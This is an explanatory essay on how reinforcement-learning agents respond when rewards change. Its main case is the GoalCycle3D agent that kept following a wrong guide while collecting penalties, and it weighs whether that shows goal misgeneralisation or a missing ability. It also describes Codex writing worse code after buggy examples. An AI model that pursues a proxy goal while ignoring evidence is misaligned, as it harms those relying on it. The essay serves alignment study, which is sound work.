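# Should a capable agent notice when its behaviour stops being rewarded?

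## What does it mean for a reward to change and for an agent to notice?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Such systems have mastered Go and steered balloons through the stratosphere. Once a system is in use, the connection between actions and rewards often changes, although the simplest theory assumes that it stays as it was during learning. An action that earned a reward yesterday may earn none today, or even incur a penalty. People tend to try something else after a few disappointments. Trained agents often carry on as before, in some cases even when the disappointing reward is among the things they observe.

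Take a warehouse robot that brings bolts to a workbench. There are two shelves, A and B, with closed bins. A scanner at the bench gives +1 for a bolt and −1 for anything else. The robot is the *agent*, and the shelves, the bench and the scanner make up its *environment*. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks an action from what it observes and remembers. Twenty trips make one *episode*, after which the stockroom returns to its starting state. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual objective, which is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return,

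$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

During training, the bolts are always on shelf A. Now and then the robot goes to shelf B. This is *exploration*, which means trying an action to learn how much reward it brings, at the risk of earning less in the meantime. Shelf B holds nuts, so the robot loses a point on each of these trips, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) until the trips become rare. The finished robot goes to shelf A every time and earns 20 points an episode. The engineers then stop training and leave the weights fixed.

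Now somebody swaps the bins. The robot goes to A twenty times, brings back a nut and loses a point each time, and finishes with −20. A robot that switched to B after three failures would have finished with 14. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Situations unlike any in training are *out-of-distribution*.

### Three events that look alike

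Discussions of "changing rewards" often run the swapped bins together with two other events.

One kind of change is to the reward rule itself. The bins stay where they are, but the factory now needs nuts, so it reprograms the scanner. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) treats such a change as "concept drift", which can leave a learned policy and its value estimates suboptimal. In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) tested this kind of change in isolation. Their learner moved around an 8 × 8 grid with a reward of, for example, 10 in one corner and −10 in the opposite one. It kept a table of how much each action was worth in each square and corrected it after every move. After 10,000 actions, the experimenters swapped the two rewards without warning. The learner moved away from the newly penalised corner when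 it was next to it, but still headed there from further off, because the lower value had to spread back through the table square by square.

When the bins are swapped, the rule stays the same, but the old behaviour no longer satisfies it. Sutton tested this case around 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, using a maze whose goal gave a reward of +1 throughout. After 1,000 time steps, when the learners usually knew the short path, a wall closed it and a longer path opened. One of the three learners received almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps. The other two reliably found the detour after about 800 steps.

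A better option can also appear while the old behaviour still earns the same reward, as when the stockroom puts bolts on a nearer shelf too. Sutton tested this by opening a shortcut after 3,000 steps while leaving the long path alone. Only one of the three learners ever used it. That learner added a bonus to each action's value in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps since it last tried the action, so neglected actions gradually became more attractive. It could not have learned of the shortcut from the rewards it was already getting. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which monitors performance for signs of trouble, likewise misses improvements in regions the agent avoids. *DARLING* (2026), a paper on detecting change, deals with the problem by forcing the agent to take a random action at set intervals and feeding the results to a change detector.

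From here on, a *payoff change* means an event after which a behaviour that used to earn reward earns less. The reprogrammed scanner and the swapped bins are payoff changes, but the new shelf is not. The swapped bins are the main subject because they are the more telling case, for two reasons. First, the agent encounters the evidence of loss just by carrying on as before, so a failure to respond can't be explained by a lack of evidence, as it could for Sutton's learners with the shortcut. Second, the designers wanted the same thing all along, so the robot's behaviour can't be defended as faithfully following an older instruction. The robot itself may be unable to tell the two payoff changes apart, though, because a trip to shelf A ends in −1 either way.

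### Where adaptation can happen

A robot can adapt to the swap in its memory, in its weights, or nowhere.

Suppose first that the policy uses only the current observation. The bins are closed, so the twentieth trip begins with the same camera image as the first, and the robot makes the same choice despite nineteen penalties. If the bins were glass and the contents of the shelves had varied in training, this policy could identify the right shelf from the image. The robot could then do well in the rearranged stockroom without adapting to anything.

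An agent with memory can change its behaviour without any change to its weights. In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent holds an internal state $z_t$, chooses the action $a_t = \pi(z_t)$, receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ and computes its next internal state, $z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, where $SU$ is a state-update function. The choice on trip four can depend, through $z$, on the penalties of trips one to three. This is *within-episode adaptation*. Meta-reinforcement learning trains for it directly by giving a network many tasks (warehouses with the bolts in different places, say), so that it learns to work out each new one from its own recent experience. Large sequence models can do something similar with a long record of past events in their input. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the hypothesis that the network runs its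 own reinforcement learning algorithm as it computes its output.

Old memories can also mislead. If the swap comes after fifteen good trips to shelf A, the record of those trips is accurate but leads the agent to the wrong shelf. According to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), the central difficulty of adapting with fixed weights in a changing world is inferring which parts of the record still apply. An outdated part may become useful again if the bins swap back.

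The remaining place is the weights. Under *continued learning* the training algorithm stays on while the agent is in use. The grid learner of Anderson and colleagues worked in this way, with an update known as Q-learning:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the difference between what the action has just brought and what was estimated. For the robot, with every trip counted on its own ($\gamma = 0$) and $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimate for shelf A starts at 1 and falls to 0 after the first penalty, then to −0.5, then −0.75. If training left the estimate for shelf B at −1, the estimate for A approaches −1 from above, so a robot that always takes the higher estimate keeps going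 to A, even though it updates that estimate after every failure. Only an exploratory trip to B would reveal the bolts, which is why the grid learner took a random action 5% of the time.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared adaptation through memory with adaptation through weight updates, using a language model that worked through 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. With fixed weights and nothing carried over between tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping earlier attempts in its input raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6%, so most of the gain came from memory. The environments did not change, however, so the experiment measured how well an agent builds up useful knowledge, not how readily it drops knowledge that has expired.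 The agents with memory also often skipped inspecting and verifying the task in front of them, a habit that would leave them badly placed after a payoff change. The weight updates helped to restore those checks.

### What noticing consists of

"Noticing" can mean simply that a drop in reward changes what the agent does next in a suitable way, and it need not imply awareness. Anderson and colleagues break this into noting an anomaly, assessing it, and guiding a response into place. For trained policies, it helps to distinguish four steps, each of which can fail while the others work: receiving the reward signal, registering that it is lower than expected, attributing the shortfall to the current behaviour, and acting differently.

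In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm receives the reward, but the policy need not. A policy with no input for the reward cannot directly observe when it changes. Beck and colleagues explain that agents built for meta-reinforcement learning differ because their observations normally include the previous action and reward. But a missing signal cannot explain every failure to notice a change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that observed its past reward and still incurred penalties by following a guide that was wrong, for reasons that remain in dispute.

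An agent can notice a shortfall in reward only if it has an expectation to compare the reward with. Anderson and colleagues describe a driverless vehicle in a Pentagon-sponsored race that ran up against a fence its sensors could not detect. It kept trying to drive forward until somebody had to shut it down to save the motors. If it had expected to make forward progress, it could have detected that something was wrong without seeing the fence. Their improved learner tracked expectations of this kind. It counted an anomaly when a reward had an unexpected value, when the wait for a reward was three times the usual, or when the average reward fell to 85% of what it expected. After three anomalies, it discarded its policy and started again. This method caught large changes quickly but also produced false alarms, and in some runs the learner went through three or four policies when the world had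 changed only once.

A robot that has registered the penalties may still attribute them to the wrong cause, such as a faulty scanner or a batch that a colleague mislabelled. A dialogue system that Anderson and colleagues worked on failed to identify its own mistake until it was modified. In the example, a user asks for "the Boston train" to go to New York, the system picks one of several trains in Boston, and the user replies "No" and repeats the request. The original system sends the same train again, whereas the modified one infers from the contradiction that it chose the wrong train and picks another.

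The last step is to change behaviour, and the size of the change matters as well as whether it happens. In the grid experiments, discarding the whole policy worked well after a drastic swap of rewards and badly after a trivial one. A version that first judged how serious the swap was, then either started afresh or explored more for a while, earned 0.567 of the ideal reward over all changes, against 0.530 for the plain learner. The margin is modest, but the plain learner never stopped learning or exploring. A policy with fixed weights has no such process, and Anderson and colleagues expect its loss of reward to persist until something else intervenes.

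Someone watching the robot return to shelf A for the twentieth time cannot tell which of the four steps has failed. A policy with no reward input would behave the same way as one that registers every penalty but has no other route to try.

### Reward among the other things that can shift

Research on distribution shift has its own way of sorting these cases. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction, in which the environment is in state $s$, the agent receives observation $o$ and takes action $a$, and a new state $s'$ and a reward $r$ follow. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

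$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

A shift occurs when the mechanism behind at least one of them changes.

| Source of the shift | Factor | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s)$ at the start of an episode | The bolts start the day on shelf B |
| Observation mechanism | $p(o\mid s)$ | A new camera mirrors the image |
| Policy implementation | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | Engineers compress the network for a cheaper chip, and its choices alter slightly |
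| Transition dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | A worn wheel makes the robot veer |
| Reward mechanism | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | The scanner now pays for nuts |

The swapped bins belong in the top row because the scanner still returns the same reward for any given state, action and result, even though the total reward falls. Wibowo and colleagues separate the source of a shift from its effects, and they treat a fall in reward as an effect that an observer may see. They therefore class studies that moved a target or a hazard without changing the reward rule as shifts in the initial state. A payoff change can begin in any of the five rows, and in four of them the reward rule stays the same.

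They also classify changes by when they happen, which may be between training and use (their out-of-distribution regime), during ongoing interaction (non-stationarity), or both. If a change comes after training and the agent adapts to it through memory, with fixed weights, the case still counts as out-of-distribution because the timing of the change defines the regime.

The source of a change in reward matters in practice. Wibowo and colleagues trained several standard algorithms on a grid, introduced a single change after 250 episodes and let learning continue for 150 more. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, had been succeeding in about 96% of episodes. After the change, its average success was 55% when the agent's starting position moved and 75% when the sizes of the rewards and penalties changed. A2C, which learns only from its latest runs, showed the opposite pattern,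 falling from 81% to 72% with the new starting position and to 63% with the new rewards. The exact figures deserve little weight, because there were only five runs per condition, results varied widely between them, and the two changes were not matched in severity. Still, coping with one kind of payoff change does not show that an agent can cope with another.

In these experiments the researchers knew what they had changed. An agent in use has to infer what changed from what it observes, and Wibowo and colleagues leave that problem open. In their example, an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera mirrors the image. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases. The agent could not tell from opening images alone, however many it saw, that two things had changed, though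 its own movements might reveal the mirroring.

The robot at shelf A seems to have an easier problem. It only needs to know that going to A is no longer rewarded and that there is another shelf, not why the bolts are gone. If the robot can observe the penalties and reach shelf B, should we expect a capable agent to notice the loss and explore? If trained policies often do not, is that a defect in the agent or a reasonable result of its training, and what would have to be different for it to try the other shelf?

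## What did the agent that followed a wrong guide do?

The agent that Shah and colleagues watched collect penalties came from an earlier DeepMind project with a different aim. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that could watch someone do an unfamiliar task, copy them on the spot, and carry on after they had left. They called this cultural transmission, after the way people pass on recipes and routes. Although the agent had trained only with a scripted bot, it could learn a route through a new landscape from a human player's recorded movements.

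The agent performed much worse when it followed a wrong guide. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) point out in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that nobody designed this behaviour, which makes the case more informative than a demonstration that researchers set up to fail.

### The task

The task, GoalCycle3D, takes place in a simulated square field 16 to 37 metres across, with bumpy ground and obstacles to go round or jump over. Large coloured spheres stand at random places in the field. A player scores by entering the spheres in the right cyclic order, which the simulator picks at random for each episode and does not reveal. The first sphere the player enters always earns +1. After that, the correct next sphere earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1. After a mistake, the player continues as if the wrong sphere had been the first. Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns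 nothing.

The correct order also works in reverse, so if red, green, purple, blue, yellow is right, then yellow, blue, purple, green, red is too. With $n$ spheres, a player who guesses a whole order at random is right with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is 1/3 for four spheres and 1/12 for five.

The agent perceives the field through a simulated LIDAR, which sends out 196 rays and returns the distance and type of whatever each one hits, plus the colour if it is a sphere. The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* (2023) specifies that the network also receives the reward from the previous step, so the agent's observations included every penalty.

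Learning to find the order alone is hard. Under the rules, a player who moves between spheres at random loses points on average. With five spheres, two of the other four are correct after the first visit, but once the player has chosen a direction, only one is correct. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the project, reports that an agent trained without a guide learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored zero.

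### How the agent learned to follow

The network has a memory, a recurrent layer of 512 units that updates at every step and feeds into the choice of action. During training, a scripted bot, the "expert", had access to the correct order and repeatedly visited the spheres in that order. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits to spheres, not for staying near the bot, so it could learn to follow only because following led it into the right spheres.

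At first, the bot is just another moving object in the LIDAR image, and agents trained without help never learned that it mattered. The team therefore added an *attention loss*, a second training objective that pushes the network to keep track of the bot by making it predict, from its memory, where the bot is relative to the agent. This loss applies only during training, and only while the bot is visible.

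The bot was often absent because of *expert dropout*, which made it disappear and reappear at random within an episode. It switched an average of 2 to 40 times over 1,800 steps, depending on the setting. An agent that only follows the bot gets little reward while the bot is gone, so dropout gives the agent a reason to remember the route.

To measure what the agent got from its guide, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* defines a cultural transmission score. Let $E$ be the guide's own total in an episode. The agent plays the same task with the guide present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), with the guide present for the first half only ($A_{\text{half}}$), and alone ($A_{\text{solo}}$). Then

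$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}.$$

An agent that doesn't use the guide has three similar totals and a score near 0. An agent that only follows matches the guide while the guide is present and earns nothing otherwise, so its totals are about $E$, $E/2$ and 0, and its score is near 0.75. An agent that follows and then remembers perfectly scores near 1. A low score is ambiguous because the agent may fail under all three conditions or play so well alone that a guide adds nothing.

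The last component was *automatic domain randomisation*, which adapts the difficulty of the training tasks to the agent. It controlled seven settings, including the size of the field, the density of obstacles, the bot's speed and how often the bot dropped out. A setting's range widened when the cultural transmission score at the edge of the range rose above 0.85, and narrowed when the score fell below 0.75. This training ran for more than 300 hours, at about four million steps an hour.

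Agents without any one of the memory, the guide or the attention loss scored zero over ten training runs of each kind. Agents without dropout followed the guide well but could not continue once it had gone. The full agent reached a cultural transmission score of 0.85 on unfamiliar four-sphere tasks with recorded human guides. It also kept following a remembered route for several stretches of 900 steps, although each training episode had lasted only 1,800 steps.

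### How closely it copied

The two correct directions make it possible to test whether the agent takes its route from the guide. Both earn the same reward, so an agent that worked out the order for itself should sometimes go the opposite way from the guide. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the guide had shown.

The agent also coped when the team added random noise, which it had never met in training, to the bot's movements. With up to 30% noise, the agent could still extract and remember the correct route, and with 50% it could still succeed by following the bot while it was there. But a noisy guide is wrong only now and then, and its route still shows the right order on the whole, so we can learn little from these tests about how the agent would handle a guide that is consistently wrong.

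*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes plots of single episodes with such guides. In one, the bot walked the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed it. This closely fits the definition of a payoff change, since following the bot earned points for the first half of the episode and then lost them. The agent did not need to explore to keep earning points, because it had just been walking the correct route. In a matching episode where the bot disappeared at the halfway point, the agent kept walking that route from memory.

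In another episode, the bot showed a wrong route from the start and vanished halfway through. The agent continued on the wrong route alone, so it can't have just been chasing the bot. It had memorised the route and kept following it despite the penalties.

Each of these examples is a single episode. Shah and colleagues also ran a larger test. They placed the trained agent, with its weights fixed, in fields 32 metres across with obstacles and five spheres. The partner now stayed for the whole episode, and was either the usual expert, a bot that moved at random, or an *anti-expert*, which always went to an incorrect next sphere. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds. The agent followed the anti-expert even as it kept incurring penalties, and scored far below a random policy.

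That comparison makes sense given how little a random policy does. It usually scores 0 or 1, presumably because it seldom enters more than one sphere. The trained agent got round the obstacles and reached sphere after sphere, so it collected penalties as fast as it would otherwise have collected points. For scale, a scripted expert averaged 23.5 points with five spheres in a flat field of the same size.

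The agent lost points because of where its partner went. The fields were larger than any the agent had trained in, but it visibly kept up with its partner, so their size does not explain the losses.

### The goal neuron

The team also looked inside the network and found one memory unit whose activity jumped when the agent entered a sphere, stayed high while it was inside, and fell as it left. They called it a *goal neuron*. It fired whether the sphere brought a reward or a penalty, which at first seems to suggest that the network did not distinguish between the two.

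However, the appendix of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that when the agent was alone, the spike was smaller if the agent received a penalty or entered the same sphere a second time for no reward. When the guide was present, penalties no longer had this effect. The team hypothesises that the unit signals an expectation of reward. If so, the agent did register penalties and missing rewards when alone, but the guide's presence stopped penalties from lowering its expectation.

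The finding is suggestive, but the evidence is thin. It rests on the activity of one unit out of 512 in a few episodes, and nobody altered the unit to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. Other units may have recorded the penalties. Still, the finding weighs against the idea that the reward input wasn't working. The signal reached the agent and, at least when the agent was alone, affected its internal activity. The breakdown in noticing seems to come later, between that activity and the choice of the next sphere.

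### What the penalties could have revealed

The published rules are simple enough that we can work out how much an agent could have learned from the penalties. The derivation below is based on those rules and is not a result from the papers.

Since direction does not matter, five spheres allow $4!/2 = 12$ different cycles. Each sphere has two correct neighbours and two wrong ones. If a guide visits all five spheres in a fixed order and always moves to a wrong neighbour, its path is the five-pointed star inside the pentagon formed by the spheres in their correct order.

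If the guide visits red, blue, green, yellow and purple, then repeats, the follower earns a point for red and loses a point for every sphere after that. Because the count restarts after each mistake, a penalty means that the sphere just entered is not next to the previous one in the correct order.

| Sphere entered | Reward | What it rules out | Cycles still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +1 | Nothing | 12 |
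| Blue | −1 | Red next to blue | 6 |
| Green | −1 | Blue next to green | 2 |
| Yellow | −1 | Green next to yellow | 1 |

The cycle that remains is red, green, purple, blue, yellow. An ideal learner who knew the rules could therefore identify it after three penalties without exploring separately, because following the wrong guide provides the evidence. It could leave the guide one sphere earlier. After two penalties, red is next to green in both remaining cycles, so going straight from green back to red is certain to earn a point.

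After twenty visits, the learner who left the guide after the third penalty would have 14 points, while an agent that kept following would have −18. A learner can also gain points overall without getting the whole order right. In a measurement the team made for another purpose, a bot that left out one of the five spheres still averaged 12.6 points.

Shah and colleagues describe the behaviour they wanted in similar terms. The agent would follow the anti-expert into its second sphere, observe the penalty, and then start to explore. The count above makes that expectation look modest, with one qualification. The ideal learner starts with the rules, whereas the network had only whatever its training had built into its weights. It would have to keep track of which pairs of spheres had failed and combine up to three such facts while crossing a field full of obstacles. (A guide that sometimes doubles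 back between the same two spheres would also stretch the process out, because a repeated penalty adds nothing.)

### The agent that learned to experiment

A network of the same design did learn to work out the order for itself in the simplest training setting, a flat, empty field with four spheres and constant difficulty. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe four phases in the training. In the first three, the agent learned to move about, with little gain in score, then to follow the bot, which raised the cultural transmission score to 0.75, and then to remember the route when the bot vanished, which raised the score to nearly 1.

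After that, the cultural transmission score fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising. The agent no longer needed the bot because it had learned to try out spheres, infer the correct cycle from the rewards, and then run that cycle, which the team calls *experimentation*. It ran the cycle more efficiently than the bot, which always walked to the centre of a sphere when touching the edge was enough. If the agent's weights were fixed at this point, it would still solve each new order from its own recent rewards, which is within-episode adaptation.

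The agent seems to have needed to follow a guide before it could begin to experiment. Agents that trained without a guide never did, because they had learned to avoid the spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore describe imitation as a bridge to adaptation.

Adaptive difficulty kept the agent that met the anti-expert from reaching the last phase, experimentation. In a version of the experiment that varied only the size of the field, the field grew by a metre whenever the cultural transmission score passed 0.8. Exploring alone became harder as the agent improved, so the guide stayed useful, the score stayed above 0.7, and the experimentation phase did not appear. The team avoided that phase deliberately because it wanted to study imitation, and the appendix of *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* gives the reason as "quite simply expediency". The finished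 agent could not solve the task in the plotted episode without a bot.

This contrast is the most direct evidence in these papers on whether a capable agent should notice when its behaviour stops being rewarded. The experimenting agent had the same kind of memory and the same reward input, and had also trained only with correct guides. So neither the network's design nor the lack of wrong guides in training made it impossible to learn from penalties. The agents differed in whether they had trained long enough, in an easy enough setting, for trial and error without a guide to be worthwhile.

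The comparison is imperfect, though. Four spheres allow only three cycles, and a derivation like the earlier one shows that a player who explores sensibly can find the order with at most one penalty. A penalty at the second sphere leaves only one possible cycle, while a point leaves two, and the result at the next sphere shows which is right. With five spheres, obstacles and a larger field, the agent has to infer more and remember it for longer. The four phases also come from a single representative training run.

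The papers do not report what the experimenting agent does with an anti-expert. That agent scored about as high without the bot as with it, so it did not need to follow it. But every bot it had met was right, so it might still have trusted a wrong one while that bot was in view. An agent can know how to test an order and still not test it when a guide seems to make testing unnecessary.

### The team's explanation and its remedy

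The team found the failure "unsurprising" because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. The training settings support this explanation, since the team varied how fast the guide moved and how often it vanished, but not whether it was right. A penalty in training could mean that the agent had strayed or misremembered, but never that the guide was mistaken, so going back to the guide was always a good response.

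This explains well why the agent trusted the anti-expert, but it explains less well why the agent kept repeating the wrong route after the bot had gone, even as the penalties continued. The missing experimentation phase seems at least as important there. The agent had learned to earn points by following a guide and by remembering the guide's route, and both methods now relied on the same mistaken guide.

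As a remedy, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* proposes training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's, in the hope that the agent would learn *selective social learning*: deciding what to take from which guide and when to explore independently. The idea comes from research on children and animals, who copy some individuals more than others.

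The proposal is plausible, and the team offered it as a hypothesis. The journal version appeared in November 2023, more than a year after Shah and colleagues published the anti-expert result. It repeats the proposal in nearly the same words and reports no test of it. Shah and colleagues also endorse the proposal, but they tested the general principle of more varied training on a different problem. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent that had always found the coin at the far end of the level learned to run to the end and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was.

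That result only partly applies here. The coin is visible on the screen, so an agent with the right habits can go straight to it without learning anything from its rewards during the game. In GoalCycle3D, a wrong guide may look exactly like a right one until the first penalty, and the agent would have to use that penalty to change course. The remedy is also difficult in practice because the training recipe depends on high-quality partners. Agents learned to follow because following earned reward, and following a guide that is often wrong earns less. Perhaps the unreliable guides should come in only after the agent has learned to follow, or in small numbers from the start, but the proposal does not specify the mixture.

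## Did the agent lack an ability or pursue another goal?

Whether training with unreliable guides would fix the agent depends on what was wrong with it. It may have been able to work out the order for itself but followed its partner anyway. This would be *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Or it may never have learned to work out an order, which would be a *capability failure*, and the new training would have to teach it that skill. Shah and colleagues present the case as goal misgeneralisation, while critics reply that we can learn little about goals from an agent with no means of adapting.

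### Two definitions

Shah and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean a little further training or, for a language model, a better prompt. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning, whether or not the network represents that goal internally. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new situation, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

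The anti-expert case clearly meets two of these conditions, since the agent scored far below zero and kept close to its partner. Its capability is harder to establish. Shah and colleagues list two abilities for this agent, traversing the environment and imitating another agent. The behaviour they hoped to see also requires the ability to explore after a penalty, and they describe no tuning that would show the agent had it. They state the intended goal only as navigating to rewarding points, but an agent with a wrong guide must first find out which points are rewarding.

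The word "quickly" also leaves a lot of room. After more than 300 hours of original training, it isn't obvious whether three hours of tuning would count as quick, or thirty. Agents that trained without any guide never learned the task, so if training from scratch with wrong guides failed in the same way, almost any successful tuning would look quick by comparison. Shah and colleagues call the definition provisional and hope for better ones. The looseness matters beyond this dispute, because evaluating what models can do is becoming a research field of its own, helped by regulators' attention and government grants, as Harding and Sharadin (2024) note in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*

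The tuning criterion comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which tested Codex, OpenAI's program-writing model. The researchers gave the models three solved problems followed by a new one. The models wrote worse code when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. An added instruction to write correct code helped only a little. A buggy example in the prompt plays much the same role as a wrong guide in the field of spheres.

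The Codex team considered whether strange prompts had left the models unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely because the training data contained a lot of poor code. The same argument can't be made for the sphere agent, because all the guides in its training were close to perfect. The Codex definition of misalignment also requires that a model be able to distinguish the situations that call for different outputs. The sphere agent would have to tell a wrong guide from a right one, and the penalties may be the only sign of the difference.

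Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take another route. They compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what a policy did. The "agent" explanation assumes that the policy was pursuing some reward function $R$, and the "device" explanation assumes that it was carrying out some fixed rule $d$ for turning inputs into actions:

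$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule was before anyone observed the policy. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location was an agent, and a probability of 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a single path and behaved randomly when it started elsewhere.

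The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which discusses a thermostat as a borderline case. "If it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" describe it about equally well. Orseau and colleagues also tested a system that turned whenever it met a wall. The device explanation made its path about a hundred billion times more probable than the agent explanation did. However, the only goals they allowed were four coloured balloons, so the test excluded any goal involving walls, such as avoiding them, which an observer might think the system was trying to do.

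Following a partner raises the same difficulty. If we record only which sphere the agent enters next, the goal "be where the partner is" and the rule "enter whichever sphere the partner enters" predict the record equally well, so which explanation is more probable depends on their prior weights. If the goal is one of 10 equally weighted goals and the rule is one of 1,000 equally weighted rules, the agent explanation is favoured by about 100 to 1. With only 10 rules, the two explanations are equally probable.

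A more detailed record would probably favour the agent explanation. The agent steers round obstacles and jumps over them, and describing this behaviour takes a long list of rules but only a short statement of a goal. Orseau and colleagues give a similar example, the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It reacts to the board without searching ahead, yet describing it as trying to win is much easier than listing its weights. But nobody can do this calculation for the sphere agent with any confidence. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define, that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, and that the framework fits systems of several agents poorly.

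Even a firm result would not end the dispute, because the definition by Langosco and colleagues does not require the policy to be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues deliberately added that requirement. An agent that follows its partner expertly but does not know how to explore would therefore count as misgeneralising its goal under the first definition and as suffering a capability failure under the second.

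### Was exploring ever among its abilities?

Critics argue that the agent failed because its surroundings changed after training and, with fixed weights, it had no way to learn from the change. In their view, this failure doesn't show that the agent was pursuing another goal, just as a satnav that sends drivers down a closed road because it has last year's map doesn't show a preference for closed roads.

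The objection that the agent lacked an ability is too strong as a claim about its design, because a network of the same design learned to experiment in an easier setting. It is more convincing as a claim about what this particular network had learned.

The best reason to think the agent pursued another goal is that it kept its abilities when its partner changed. With a wrong guide, it still found its way round obstacles, kept up with its partner and remembered the route it had been shown. When Shah and colleagues instead flipped its observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, as you would expect from an agent that had simply lost its ability. In a short account of the work, they describe the agent as competently pursuing the goal "follow the red agent". The difference also matters for safety, since Langosco and colleagues point out that an incapable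 agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

This reply shows that the failure was not a general breakdown, but the abilities that survived are all ones the agent needs for following. To find an order alone, it would also have to treat a penalty as evidence, remember which moves had failed, and try one it had not yet tested. In other examples of goal misgeneralisation, such as the coin that moved in CoinRun, the intended goal and the *proxy goal* (the one that coincided with it in training) require nearly the same skills. An agent that reaches the wrong place in those examples could presumably have reached the right one, but the same inference does not hold for the spheres.

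The episode in which the guide switched from a correct route to a wrong one is better evidence that the agent was pursuing another goal. The agent seems to have been able to stay on the rewarded route it had just been walking, but it followed the guide anyway. However, this is only one episode, and there are other possible explanations. The guide's new path may have overwritten the old one in the agent's memory, or the agent may never have learned to compare two routes by their recent rewards.

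The second of those answers makes the boundary between lacking an ability and pursuing another goal look doubtful, because choosing well between two options is also an ability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. To evaluate a target, the agent has to understand whether and how it could get there, and that understanding has to hold up in new situations like any other ability. An estimator that rejects bad targets makes the agent less likely to pursue the wrong thing, so an improvement in this ability also looks like an improvement in the agent's goals.

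*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a cleaner, mathematical version of goal misgeneralisation. Suppose two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. Training that guarantees only a robustly capable agent that does as well as possible in the training situations may then produce one that pursues the unintended goal. The proof uses an agent with a correct model of its environment. The equivalent in the field of spheres would be an agent that understood how the order works and what the penalties implied, and followed the anti-expert anyway. Nothing published about the real agent shows that it understood this much, so the theorem shows that such a failure is possible but not that it occurred here.

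### Why watching more episodes would not be enough

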